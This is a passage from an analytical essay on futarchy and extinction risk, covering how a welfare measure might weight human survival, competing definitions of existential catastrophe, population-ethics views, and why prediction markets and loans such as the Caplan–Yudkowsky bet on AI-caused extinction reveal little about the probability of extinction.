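With a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner tolerates a 45 percent risk of extinction at θ = 1, but only 0.28 percent at θ = 1.5 and about 0.001 percent at θ = 2. At θ = 0.7 the planner accepts any risk short of certainty, because expected welfare with the technology is infinite. Growiec and Prettner prefer θ = 1.5 because most empirical estimates are above 1. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether estimates from individual behaviour also apply to humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

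The result depends just as much on the utility assigned to extinction. Growiec and Prettner set it at zero, the same as life at bare subsistence. Their published figures fit a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times subsistence, which would mean that someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar a year. At θ = 1.5, this gives the present world a utility of about 1.99 out of a possible 2, so growth can add almost nothing. If consumption started at 50 times subsistence, the same formula would put the highest tolerable risk at nearly 9 percent instead of 0.28 percent. To derive a ceiling on risk this way, the legislature still has to decide how bad extinction is.

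The effect of patience on the tolerable risk depends on θ. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, and their figures support this at θ = 1. At θ = 1.5, however, lowering the discount rate from 3 percent to 0.2 percent reduces the tolerable risk from 0.28 percent to 0.08 percent. When utility has an upper limit, faster growth mainly brings forward gains that would have come anyway, while extinction also takes away the distant future that a patient planner cares about.

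Growiec and Prettner also calculate how far away extinction must be for the planner to accept the technology even if extinction were certain to follow. With a discount rate of 3 percent and θ = 1.5, it must be at least 196 years away. The planner does value the years lost to extinction, but at that discount rate all the years after the 196th together carry less than 0.3 percent of the total weight.

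At θ = 1, and with the same growth and discount rates, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This is less of a hardship than it sounds. If consumption grew by 30 percent a year, it would return to its original level in about seven years, so the loss amounts to a seven-year delay in growth. The figure is also less sensitive to the starting level of consumption. At 50 times subsistence, the planner would still give up about 75 percent.

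### Life expectancy as the measure

McCluskey (2005), in *What a Futarchy should maximize*, considers the choice of a welfare measure the weakest part of the case for futarchy and proposes replacing GDP with life expectancy. Life expectancy seems to correlate fairly well with wealth and happiness, and people may accept it more easily than a monetary measure. McCluskey concedes that using it would encourage doctors to keep the hearts of brain-dead patients beating and officials to restrict skiing and rock-climbing, but he doubts that existing governments are much less biased.

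The usual measure of life expectancy leaves out the risk of extinction, even though extinction would end every life. Statisticians take the share of people at each age who died in a recent year and work out how long a newborn would live, on average, if those death rates never changed. A catastrophe that hasn't happened has killed nobody, so the risk of it doesn't affect those rates.

In a simplified population where everyone has a 1.25 percent chance of dying each year regardless of age, life expectancy is 80 years. An additional extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year lowers a newborn's true expectation to about 74, but the tables continue to show 80 for as long as humanity survives. Traders would therefore ignore the six-year difference. By contrast, the tables would immediately reflect a pandemic that killed 1 percent of the population.

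Statisticians could add the extinction hazard to their life tables if they had an estimate of it. Even then, the measure would count extinction only as a large number of individual deaths. A policy that lowered everyone's ordinary chance of dying by 0.1 percentage points and raised the extinction hazard by the same amount would leave life expectancy almost unchanged. But extinction, unlike ordinary deaths, would leave nobody alive to have children.

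*The Paradox of Doom*, by Growiec and Prettner, works out this difference formally. In its model, humanity faces a constant extinction hazard, h, and each person has a constant chance, m, of dying in any year that humanity survives. A selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − h)(1 − m) and has no reason to care which danger kills her. Someone who cares equally about all her descendants also counts births, so if b is the birth rate, the factor becomes (1 − h)(1 − m)(1 + b). When births replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1 and only 1 − h is left. Growiec and Prettner reach the same result in the long run for a planner who adds up everyone's welfare. They also consider a "selfish gene" perspective, in which a child carries only half of a parent's genes, so it makes up for only part of the loss when the parent dies. Births do not offset the risk of extinction in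 any of these cases.

### Whether danger weakens the case for prevention

The paradox in the title of Growiec and Prettner's paper is that people who come to think extinction is more likely should become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. The formula u/h partly supports this. Cutting this year's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 1u when the later hazard rate is 0.1 percent but only 0.5u when it is 0.2 percent, because a civilisation saved from one danger will, on average, be destroyed sooner by another.

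A fixed cut against a permanently higher hazard is only one kind of prevention. If a programme halves this year's risk and the hazard rate is otherwise constant, its value is h/2 × u/h, or 0.5u, whether the danger is large or small. Permanently halving the rate adds u/h, which falls from 500u to 250u as the starting rate rises from 0.2 to 0.4 percent. If the danger is temporary, halving it is worth more when the danger is greater. With a risk of 0.1 percent in every later year, halving this year's risk is worth 25u if that risk is 5 percent and 1u if it is 0.2 percent.

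Growiec and Prettner derive discount factors but do not model the cost or effectiveness of prevention, so their results do not establish the paradox in general. They allow one exception, which is that people who believed a measure would reduce the risk could both approve it and become more patient. This exception is large, since few people would pay for prevention they expected to fail.

### Why the hazard rate has to come from outside

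Growiec and Prettner stress that the calculation uses people's beliefs about the hazard rate, not the actual rate. The formula u/h gives a result whether the hazard rate is a careful estimate or a wild guess. A ceiling is useless until someone estimates the risk to compare with it, and a corrected life table needs an extinction hazard to add to ordinary death rates. Officials cannot recover the hazard rate from the welfare measure, because they would only get back the figure they put in.

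Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, shows how much can depend on that number. He asks whether governments and donors should try to speed up science, which raises incomes and improves health but may also help people engineer deadly viruses. His extinction forecasts come from a tournament that included specialists and superforecasters, who have a good record on shorter-term questions. The specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters'.

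In one version of Clancy's model, the specialists' figures make faster science harmful if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, the value u/h gives at a hazard rate of 1 percent a year. On the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more for faster science to be harmful. A government that valued the future at somewhat more than 100 years of present welfare would therefore slow science down or speed it up depending on whose figures it used.

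## What counts as survival and how much it weighs

Clancy's forecasters disagree about a probability. A legislature that writes a survival term into its welfare measure must also decide which event the term refers to and how many points to deduct for that event.

### Three definitions of existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk. Under his 2013 definition, an existential catastrophe is either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord shortened this in 2020 to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His version still covers extinction, because an extinct species has no potential.

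Cotton-Barratt and Ord test Bostrom's wording on a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. If we call the takeover an existential catastrophe and humanity later escapes, the loss wasn't permanent. If we don't call it one, we leave out the kind of event the concept is meant to cover. Their own definition, the loss of a large fraction of expected value, avoids the dilemma because expected value can fall by degrees. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 1 percent. The takeover lowers expected value from 100 to 1. If the regime later eliminates the chance of escape, expected value falls from 1 to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe. If people escape instead, expected value rises back to 100, which they call an "existential eucatastrophe".

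These verdicts depend on how bad the regime is. If life under it were worth 10, closing the last way out would lower expected value only from 10.9 to 10, a loss too small to count as a large fraction.

Greaves argues that "potential", once someone makes it precise, leads back to expected value. It might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. But a regime with a 1 percent chance of overthrow leaves the best future possible, so potential in this sense would not fall at all. It might instead mean expected value on the assumption that humanity follows the best available course. That assumption removes lasting dictatorships from the calculation, although they are among the cases that worry people most. Her own test counts an event as an existential catastrophe if

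(expected value without the event) − (expected value with it) > α × (value lost if humanity died out at once, painlessly)

where α is some large fraction. She suggests 90 percent, but thinks 50 would also be reasonable. A regime that cut expected value from 100 to 30 would be an existential catastrophe at 50 percent and not at 90.

An agency would find this test hard to apply. In one of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship has technology that makes it permanent, but only its inner circle knows, and everyone else still has hope. If the agency updated its forecast on each piece of news, it would count the public's discovery of the truth as an existential catastrophe. Greaves would rather judge an event by what it causes than by what it reveals, and the discovery causes no loss. To apply her approach, the agency would need a causal model of the whole future. It could use actual outcomes instead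 of expectations, but then it couldn't be certain whether a takeover was an existential catastrophe until the regime had either fallen or outlasted humanity.

### A definition that refers to itself

These definitions become circular only when a legislature copies them into the welfare measure, as happened with the penalty that allowed two rulings on the same regime. The reason is easier to see with a fixed threshold.

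Suppose the law starts from a base score for ordinary welfare and subtracts 20 points if a catastrophe occurs. A catastrophe is defined as any outcome whose final value is under 50.

| Base score | Value if officials rule "no catastrophe" | Value if officials rule "catastrophe" | Rulings that fit the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 60 | only "no catastrophe" |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | both |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | only "catastrophe" |

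If the base score is 80, a ruling of catastrophe lowers the measure to 60, which is not under 50, so the ruling is false. If the base score is 60, either ruling would be true once made, because a ruling of catastrophe lowers the measure to 40 and a ruling of no catastrophe leaves it at 60. The same happens at every base score from 50 up to, but not including, 70. A trader who knew for certain that the base score would be 60 still couldn't tell whether a contract on the measure would pay 60 or 40.

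The legislature could tell officials to take the higher value whenever both rulings fit. The law would then in effect define a catastrophe as a base score under 50. If officials had to take the lower value instead, the threshold would in effect be 70. Either instruction removes the circularity, because whether something counts as a catastrophe would depend only on the base score.

That solution has several problems. A base score of 50 stays at 50, but a base score of 49 drops to 29, so a small error in the statistics can move the measure by 21 points. If the base score is mostly income, a rich tyranny can score at least 50 and avoid the deduction. The law also has to specify how long the score must stay low. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates so many tortured people in one century that the loss matches human extinction, after which life returns to normal. She suggests excluding such cases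 by requiring permanence. Statisticians cannot record that a low score is permanent, so the law would need a substitute, such as twenty consecutive years under 50.

### Extinction as a plain fact

A legislature can also avoid circularity by tying the penalty to extinction, which doesn't depend on the welfare measure. But then a permanent dictatorship would lower the base score year by year and leave the survival term unchanged. The survival term also wouldn't change if a nuclear war reduced the survivors to subsistence for good, or if climate change permanently lowered the number of people the Earth could support. All three are among the cases that Greaves wants a definition to cover.

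The legislature must also decide who counts as human. Greaves is not alarmed by the prospect of our descendants evolving into a new species or moving to other planets. She concludes that the best definition based on extinction is something like the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Officials would find this harder to apply than a headcount because they would have to judge whether our successors were sentient. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are existential risks just about humanity*, likewise extends the definition to humanity's "descendants".

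Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes a future with no human bodies but billions of minds running on computers, all derived from scans of people and with a psychology much like ours. He argues that whether humanity has survived in this future depends on why we wanted it to survive. Someone who thinks of humanity as an existing thing worth conserving will look for physical and mental similarity, while someone who cares which values govern the future may accept descendants very different from us, provided they changed for good reasons.

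Hard cases are rarer when the date is nearer. A law based on whether any *Homo sapiens* are alive in 2100 needs no theory of what makes a mind human and no definition of "premature".

Legislators who find extinction too narrow can count other facts as well. Greaves points out that a definition can describe the cases its author thinks most important instead of using words like "value". For example, a law might count one government ruling every country for fifty years without an election. An agency could check whether that had happened, but the test would miss any tyranny that held sham elections.

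### Whose values a definition contains

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) think that value should not appear in the definition at all. They argue that the usual definitions include the beliefs of a small group, such as total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest sum of wellbeing, and transhumanism, which sees value in forms of life beyond the human. Their example is a humanity that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's classification would count this as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, because humanity would never reach technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, and only some consequentialists are utilitarians.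 They would study how humanity might die out separately from whether that would be bad.

A defender of the expected-value definition can answer that it commits nobody to utilitarianism. Someone who admires the stable, low-technology society can give it full value and so count no loss. This is a fair defence of the philosophers' definition, but not of an official one, because officials have to use somebody's values. Greaves doubts that a purely descriptive definition would help people who disagree. Either they will agree on which events are existential catastrophes and disagree about how bad those are, or they will agree on how bad existential catastrophes are and disagree about which events qualify. She sees no clear advantage in either.

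A futarchy has a reason to separate what counts as survival from how much it weighs, because traders can't be paid until they agree on what has happened, while the legislature exists to decide how bad it is. Cremer and Kemp's separation of facts from ethics fits this division of labour well, whether or not one accepts their complaint about utilitarians. They themselves say that an unrepresentative view may still be correct.

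A yes-or-no category also hides the differences between futures in which humanity survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) makes this objection to Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1 percent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove it, but its authoritarian control would make civilisation 5 percent less valuable forever. If an undamaged future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Under Bostrom's rule, altruists should still choose the world government, because only the reduction in risk counts.

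The rule would do little harm if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to ideal. Bostrom has suggested that they might be, because civilisations that are good enough would tend to converge on the best path. The essay's counterexample is an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. Another possible reason for the division is that value has an upper limit, which any free, happy and peaceful society would come near. The essay describes this idea as intuitive, since hardly anyone would swap such a society for a 0.1 percent chance of a better one and a 99.9 percent chance of extinction. But it argues that the idea doesn't justify so sharp a division, and that accepting the division would also require confidence about which moral view is right. Groups with different aims might also divide the future's resources between them, which would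 produce many futures of middling value.

If the essay is right, the 20-point penalty at a base score of 50 is a mistake, because societies at 49 and 51 are nearly the same. Degrees of tyranny or poverty belong in the base score. Even a critic of Bostrom can accept that extinction is different, because it leaves no society to have a base score.

### How many points extinction costs

Policies A and B show how exact the weight needs to be. If extinction scores x instead of zero, the expected values are

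A: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01x = 99 + 0.01x
B: 0.95 × 101 + 0.05x = 95.95 + 0.05x

and B wins only if x is above 76.25. A legislator who scores extinction at 0 and one who scores it at 70 can both vote for A without settling their differences. Closer choices would divide them. If B's risk were 1.01 percent, barely above A's, B would win unless extinction scored below about −9,800.

Some formulas contain a weight that nobody seems to have chosen. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, devoted the 2026 Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania to extinction. The text, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), puts survival into the standard welfare formula of economics:

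W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(cₜ) Sₜ dt

The integral adds up the utility of consumption, u(cₜ), over all future time, discounted at rate ρ. The survival term Sₜ is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. The time after extinction therefore adds zero, and the weight of extinction depends on how far above zero economists set the utility of ordinary life.

Population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist, offers several ways to choose the weight. For each, 100 stands for whatever counts on that view if humanity survives under policy A.

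The total view adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. If future people would have ten times as much total welfare as people have had so far, extinction today scores about 9. It would score above 76.25 only if more than three-quarters of all human welfare were already in the past. Even that threshold is favorable to B, because it is based on B raising the total for all of history by 1 percent. If B helped only the present generation, its gain would be a tiny fraction of a point, and extinction would have to score almost 100 for B to win.

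The average view looks at average welfare across everyone who ever lives. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average of 70, and another 100 billion would follow with an average of 130, so that the overall average is 100. Extinction now would leave it at about 70, and A wins. If the averages were 80 and 120, extinction would score about 80, and B would win. In practice this view can resemble the total view more than it seems to. Adding n lives with welfare w to N lives with average a changes the average by

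n(w − a)/(N + n)

When n is small compared with N, each new life adds almost the same amount, so the number of new lives matters again, although only welfare above the existing average counts as a gain. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, cite a similar general result that the recommendations of average views converge on those of additive views when enough lives are unaffected by our choices.

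On a strict person-affecting view, people who never come into existence lose nothing, so only those already alive count. If a sudden catastrophe killed them after they had enjoyed half of their lifetime welfare, extinction would score 50, and A would win. If humanity instead died out because people could no longer have children, everyone already alive would live out their lives but lose perhaps 10 points to loneliness and disappointed hopes. Extinction would then score 90, and B would win. A legislature with this view therefore can't score extinction without specifying how it would happen.

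Mogensen surveys views on which extinction could score more than 100. Late in life, the philosopher Derek Parfit leaned towards thinking that the good in the future would outweigh the bad, but he wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. David Benatar claims that it would be better if there were no more people, because of the suffering in their lives. Others think of the animals that humans harm, and Paul Taylor supposed that the rest of the living world would greet our end with a hearty "Good riddance!" For someone who agrees with Benatar or Taylor, B's extra risk counts in its favour. Concern for animals can also favour human survival. Leigh reports an argument that most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish, and that future humans might be able to help them.

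### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Parfit compared a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. He argued that, on the total view, the difference between these two is greater than the difference between the first and no catastrophe, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. He assumes that the population recovers, and Alexandrie and Eden check whether standard models of fertility predict that.

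The ratio is the share of all present and future lives lost in a disaster divided by the share of present lives lost. For extinction, it is 100/100, or 1. If a disaster kills half of humanity and the population soon recovers, the long-run loss might be 1 percent, for a ratio of 1/50, or 0.02. If the population stays at half its former level forever, the ratio is 50/50, which is also 1.

In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population, so it recovers after a disaster. Each survivor has more land, becomes richer and has more children, until the population returns to its old level. This recovery does not follow if social norms decide how many children people have, because families of the same size as before would leave the population permanently smaller. In the Barro-Becker model, which economists often use for modern fertility, workers earn higher wages when they are scarce,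 so parents give up more income to spend time on children. When Alexandrie and Eden put standard figures into this model, disasters that killed less than about 13 percent of people had a proportionally smaller effect in the long run, while larger ones short of extinction had a proportionally greater effect. The ratio of long-run effect to initial deaths was highest for disasters that killed about 35 percent.

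They warn readers not to conclude much from that calibration. Their firmer result is that if a war killed half the population and destroyed half the capital, the population would stay at half its prewar size. Wages and wealth per person would not change, so in economic models of fertility, survivors have no reason to have larger families. This leaves out the effect of a smaller population on technological progress, and Malthusian limits might return one day.

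A legislature that holds the total view should therefore not rely on a survival term alone. On that view, a war that permanently halved the population would be about half as bad as extinction, but a term that counts only extinction would give it no weight. Including total population in the base score would correct this without requiring anyone to decide whether the war was an existential catastrophe.

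### What present people would pay

Governments already put a price on small risks of death. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should apply the same method to catastrophes, and that this doesn't require deciding what future generations are worth. If people will each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 of them will together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

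Shulman and Thornley propose spending less than $400 billion over a decade on vaccines, detection of new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They assume that this would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would lower an American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that would save 181,500 lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 percent. About $517 billion of the benefit would go to Americans alive today. With the assumptions they prefer, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

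The size of the cut in risk is their own judgement, and the result depends on it. If the cut were 0.05 points, the cautious version of the programme would cost more than it returned.

Shulman and Thornley's case against a much higher weight is political. A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation. Voters would not keep such a government in office. Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as such a policy would. They add that advocates of future generations could still persuade people to pay for refuges and similar projects, and that governments should then fund them.

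Economists derive the value of a statistical life from small risks, which limits its use as a weight on extinction. Policy B's extra risk of 4 percentage points is 400 times the 1 in 10,000 often used in studies. Scaling up in proportion implies that each American should be willing to pay $472,000 to avoid it, which most could not afford. Leigh cites more careful calculations by the economist Charles Jones on spending to reduce existential risk from AI. Some versions of Jones's model justify spending 1 percent of GDP a year with no weight on future generations, and his main version justifies over 8 percent. Leigh wants to go further because he finds it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value. He also notes that citizens talk about being good ancestors. If they mean it, what they will pay for refuges should already reflect some of that concern.

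Alexandrie and Eden's ratios of long-run to short-run losses show where extra money does the most good only if governments already divide their spending well from the standpoint of people now alive. Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States does not, because preventing catastrophes would save American lives more cheaply than many existing transport and environmental rules do.

### Who sets the weight

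In *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, Hanson lists five ways to make such trade-offs. An elected legislature could amend the formula, as in his original proposal. The state could let people sell their citizenships and maximise the combined market value of citizenships, land and other national assets. Officials could repeatedly offer a random citizen a choice between two packages of outcomes and fit a formula to the choices. Every citizen could submit a complete formula, and officials could add the formulas together. Citizens could also rate their own year, as Merkle proposed. In Hanson's polls the legislature was the most popular, followed by market value and then random packages.

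Hanson mentions a variant that is 1 if the nation survives "in some sufficient form" over a very long time and 0 if it doesn't. It would rank A above B, 0.99 to 0.95. A slightly better chance of survival would also outweigh any amount of poverty, and someone would have to define "sufficient".

Choices between the random packages could directly reveal a weight on extinction. An official might offer a citizen welfare of 100 with a 1 percent risk of extinction, or 101 with a 5 percent risk. If she maximises expected utility and chooses the first, she scores extinction below 76.25 on the same scale, and further questions would narrow the range. Her answers might depend on the wording, though. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of lay attitudes to extinction in which the results depended heavily on the framing of the questions.

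To find out what people would put in the formula, Hanson ran 25 polls on the social network X for *Seek What Outcomes Via Futarchy?*. Protecting freedoms ranked first among 32 possible goals, and the median respondent chose a discount rate of 2.1 percent a year, at which welfare a century away counts about an eighth as much as welfare today. Hanson fears that slow cultural change will cause civilisation to collapse, so he included the date when a million people live in space, which a collapse would delay or prevent. That goal ranked 18th, just ahead of population and fertility. He concluded that people's values would have to change a great deal before futarchy could prevent a collapse.

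Response rates were unusually low, and the people who answer Hanson's polls don't represent any electorate. The ranking is also weak evidence of how people view extinction, since someone can dread the end of humanity and have no interest in living in space. In other polls, which Hanson reports in *What Do Humans Want?*, respondents ranked 16 goals for themselves, their nation, the world and other groups. Survival was not among the 16. Liberty ranked far above the other goals for the nation, but priorities changed with the size of the group, so a world government might choose a different measure from a national one. A reader from Australia commented that the list felt American and that people without peace and safety would usually put those first.

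In *Futarchy Futurism*, Hanson explains why he expects public argument to move from facts to values if futarchy spreads. One reader objected that many of the goals he lists are only means. People want to stop global warming because of its consequences, and traders could forecast those. Survival can also be a means, since a supporter of the total view wants it for the sake of later lives. A bonus for survival avoids double counting only when survival is treated as an end, as it is by someone who wants to conserve humanity for its own sake.

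A legislature can choose a weight without begging the question, as long as the weight alone doesn't settle which policy is better. A legislature that scores extinction at zero will still choose B if the risk turns out to be 0.5 percent instead of 5, so traders still have to estimate the risk. Legislators could cheat by picking a weight to suit a policy they already favoured. But the same weight would then apply to every other proposal, which discourages this, and fixing the weight before anyone proposes a policy would make cheating harder still. Otherwise the choice is an open value judgement, like a transport department's decision to value a statistical life at $11.8 million. People can see the figure and object to it. The unborn can't, so their interests count only as far as living voters care about them.

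Part of the weight is a factual question. On the total view, the loss from extinction depends on how many people would otherwise have lived, which legislators have no special knowledge of. They could vote instead on what a future life is worth. If the law counted each future life as a tenth of a present one, and forecasters expected another 80 billion people, extinction would count as much as 16 billion present deaths, 8 billion for the people now alive and 8 billion for the people who would never live. If the forecast rose to 800 billion, the total would rise to 88 billion without another vote.

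## Markets that pay out only if humanity survives

In a futarchy, the legislature can decide how bad extinction would be, but it relies on traders to estimate how likely extinction is. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, and this also affects the opposite bet, that humanity will survive, even though that bet pays in full.

### What an extinction contract is worth

What traders will pay for a contract depends on how likely it is to pay and how much they would value the money if it did:

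price = chance of the event × worth of a dollar if the event happens

The second factor is how much a future dollar is worth today. Suppose people would pay 68 cents today for a guaranteed dollar in ten years, and a bridge has a 30 percent chance of being open by then. A contract that pays a dollar in ten years if the bridge is open should sell for about 20 cents, and one that pays a dollar if it isn't should sell for about 48 cents. Together they cost 68 cents, the same as a safe bond that pays a dollar in ten years, because exactly one of them will pay. An observer can therefore divide 20 by 68 to recover the chance of roughly 30 percent.

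For a "yes" contract on extinction within ten years, the second factor is zero, so the contract is worth nothing however high the risk. The "no" contract pays only if humanity survives, and so does a government bond, since extinction would leave no treasury to pay and no bondholder to be paid. If the exchange is as reliable as the treasury, the bond and the "no" contract pay the same dollar in the same circumstances, so both should cost 68 cents. Dividing the contract's price by the bond's price to estimate the chance of survival therefore gives 100 percent, whatever the actual risk.

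The price of "no" can still fall when traders see more danger. If traders who had ignored extinction came to believe it had a 20 percent chance, and nothing else changed, they would pay only about 54 cents for the "no" contract and the same for the bond. Anyone who already knows the interest rate therefore learns nothing more from the contract's price.

Extinction is the most extreme of the outcomes that could spoil a bet. Fox's *Bets on an Extreme Future* lists others, including an extreme utopia, an extreme dystopia and a future in which the bettors' minds have merged with others. If everything were free, for example, a winning trader would have little use for the money.

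### Play-money questions

On Manifold, a forecasting site, people use a play currency called mana to bet on questions, including some about extinction. *The curve of AI death*, by a trader who writes questions for the site, calls the prices on questions such as whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2040 uninformative and more like opinion polls. Traders who hold "yes" can't benefit from being right, because they would be dead. Those who hold "no" can win, but they wait years for a small return when other questions would pay them sooner.

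The wait explains why the price of "yes" can stay above zero even though "yes" is worthless. Suppose "yes" on a ten-year question trades at 5 cents and "no" at 95. Someone who buys "no" ties up 95 cents for ten years to gain 5, a return of about half a percent a year. If she can earn 4 percent elsewhere, she won't pay more than 68 cents for "no", so "yes" can trade anywhere up to 32 cents without attracting anyone to correct the price. Prices of 10 cents and 25 cents are then equally compatible with a real risk of zero.

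Someone might still buy "yes" in the hope of selling it later to a more frightened trader. But the last buyer gets nothing, so this is a bet that other traders will become more frightened, which may happen because of new evidence or a popular film.

The problem remains when traders bet real money. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* proposes a hundred questions about the future of AI on Polymarket, a real-money exchange, each with $1 million to support trading. A reader replied by describing people who bet against extinction for "free internet points", reasoning that if they were wrong they would be dead, and asked why anyone would put real money on extinction if that position cannot win.

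*The curve of AI death* proposes questions about the number of deaths instead, which an exchange can settle while people are alive. But when one trader asked whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the pathogen, the question writer hadn't decided. The reader who mentioned internet points had a more basic objection to questions about large falls in population, which is that traders consider only the futures in which they can collect. If there is a 3 percent chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and a 5 percent chance of one that kills everyone, traders put the chance of losing at least a tenth of the population at 3/95, or about 3 percent, when it is really 8 percent.

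### Loans as bets

Nobody can collect on a bet after extinction, but a person who expects extinction can be paid in advance. Garett Jones, writing for Econlib (2012), called this an "uninsurance policy". The pessimist takes the money now and, unlike an ordinary insurer, pays out only if there is no disaster. Jones thought that a pessimist who received $1 might have to promise $2 in twelve years if he could put up collateral, and perhaps $4 if he couldn't, which amounts to interest of about 6 or 12 percent a year. In Jones's view, the pessimist's main obstacle was persuading anyone that he would repay.

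The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI may destroy humanity. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned" AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. By "nonaligned" they meant, roughly, AI outside human control. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses AI to end the world. The world has not ended if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface on that date. If either man dies, his heirs take over his side, though Yudkowsky's heir has to pay only after inheriting more than $200.

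*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second bet on the same terms, with Greg Colburn. Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists at the start of 2030.

To see what such a bet might reveal, take $100 now against $200 in ten years. If p is the chance of extinction in that time, the pessimist receives $100 for certain and repays $200 with probability 1 − p. If he cares equally about money now and money later, he breaks even when

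100 = (1 − p) × 200

so p is 50 percent. If he is impatient and gives future money 4 percent less weight for each year of waiting, $200 in ten years weighs on him like $135 today. The equation becomes 100 = (1 − p) × 135, and p falls to about 26 percent. The same calculation for the two real bets gives:

| Bet | Time until repayment | Interest above inflation | Break-even risk, no impatience | Break-even risk, impatience of 4% a year |
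|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 against $200 | 10 years | 7.2% a year | 50% | 26% |
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | 13 years | 5.5% a year | 50% | 17% |
| Caplan and Colburn | just under 4 years | at least 19% a year | 50% | about 42% |

We can't conclude that Yudkowsky put the risk above 17 percent or that Colburn put it above 42. Yudkowsky commented under Caplan's post that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view. He had lost two bets in 2016, Caplan had won all of his, and Yudkowsky wanted to exploit this pattern by having Caplan bet on the world's survival.

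### Why a cheaper loan is better at any probability

The economist Scott Sumner asked in the same discussion how the bet differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage either if the world ended.

Suppose the pessimist can borrow $100 from a bank at 3 percent above inflation. After ten years he will owe $134, compared with $200 under the bet. If humanity dies out, he pays nothing in either case. The loan leaves him $66 better off if humanity survives and no worse off if it doesn't, whether he puts the risk at 1 percent or 90 percent. If the bank charges 10 percent, he will owe $259, and the bet is better, again at any probability. His choice between the bet and the loan therefore depends only on which has the lower interest rate. Caplan described his wager with Yudkowsky as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent, because at that rate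 he could double his money by 2030 without betting.

A pessimist might still have good reasons to bet. Banks lend only to people with enough income or collateral, while Caplan asked for neither. A public bet also puts two people's predictions on record, and Sumner thought this could justify the bet.

Deciding to borrow doesn't show that someone expects extinction. A person who takes $100 now and promises $200 in ten years may see a serious risk of never having to repay, but anyone whose impatience exceeds 7.2 percent a year would accept the same deal without expecting any disaster. The borrower might also die first. As a reader of Fox's post pointed out, a personal bet on extinction before 2040 is a bet that either humanity or the bettor will be dead by then. If a man with no heirs has a 10 percent chance of dying within ten years from other causes and puts extinction at 2 percent, the chance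 that he never has to repay is nearly 12 percent, mostly because of those other causes.

The lender, by contrast, worries that a pessimist who expects doom will spend everything and have nothing left to repay with if the world survives. The lender could demand $200 as security, but then the pessimist would hand over more than he receives. A house works better as collateral because he can go on living in it. A reader of Econlib observed that a homeowner who takes out a mortgage has both the house and the money until the end.

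Caplan writes that he has never met anyone afraid of AI who claimed to be borrowing massively, and he thinks such people would be if they took their own predictions seriously. *The curve of AI death* objects that heavy debt is a poor strategy even for people who expect disaster soon, because it ruins them if they are wrong.

A simple model of saving supports the objection. Suppose a woman will earn $500,000 in each of two decades, isn't impatient and can borrow or lend at 3 percent above inflation. Her utility in each decade is the logarithm of her spending, so each extra dollar means less to her the more she spends. If she sees no risk of extinction, she saves about $64,000 in the first decade. If she thinks humanity has a 30 percent chance of dying out before the second, she borrows about $13,000. The change is large, but her debt is modest because there is still a 70 percent chance that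 she will have to live on what remains. Fear of extinction may therefore show up mostly as missing savings, which outsiders can easily overlook. Fox notes that most people who don't save for retirement are just improvident.

### How fear could raise interest rates

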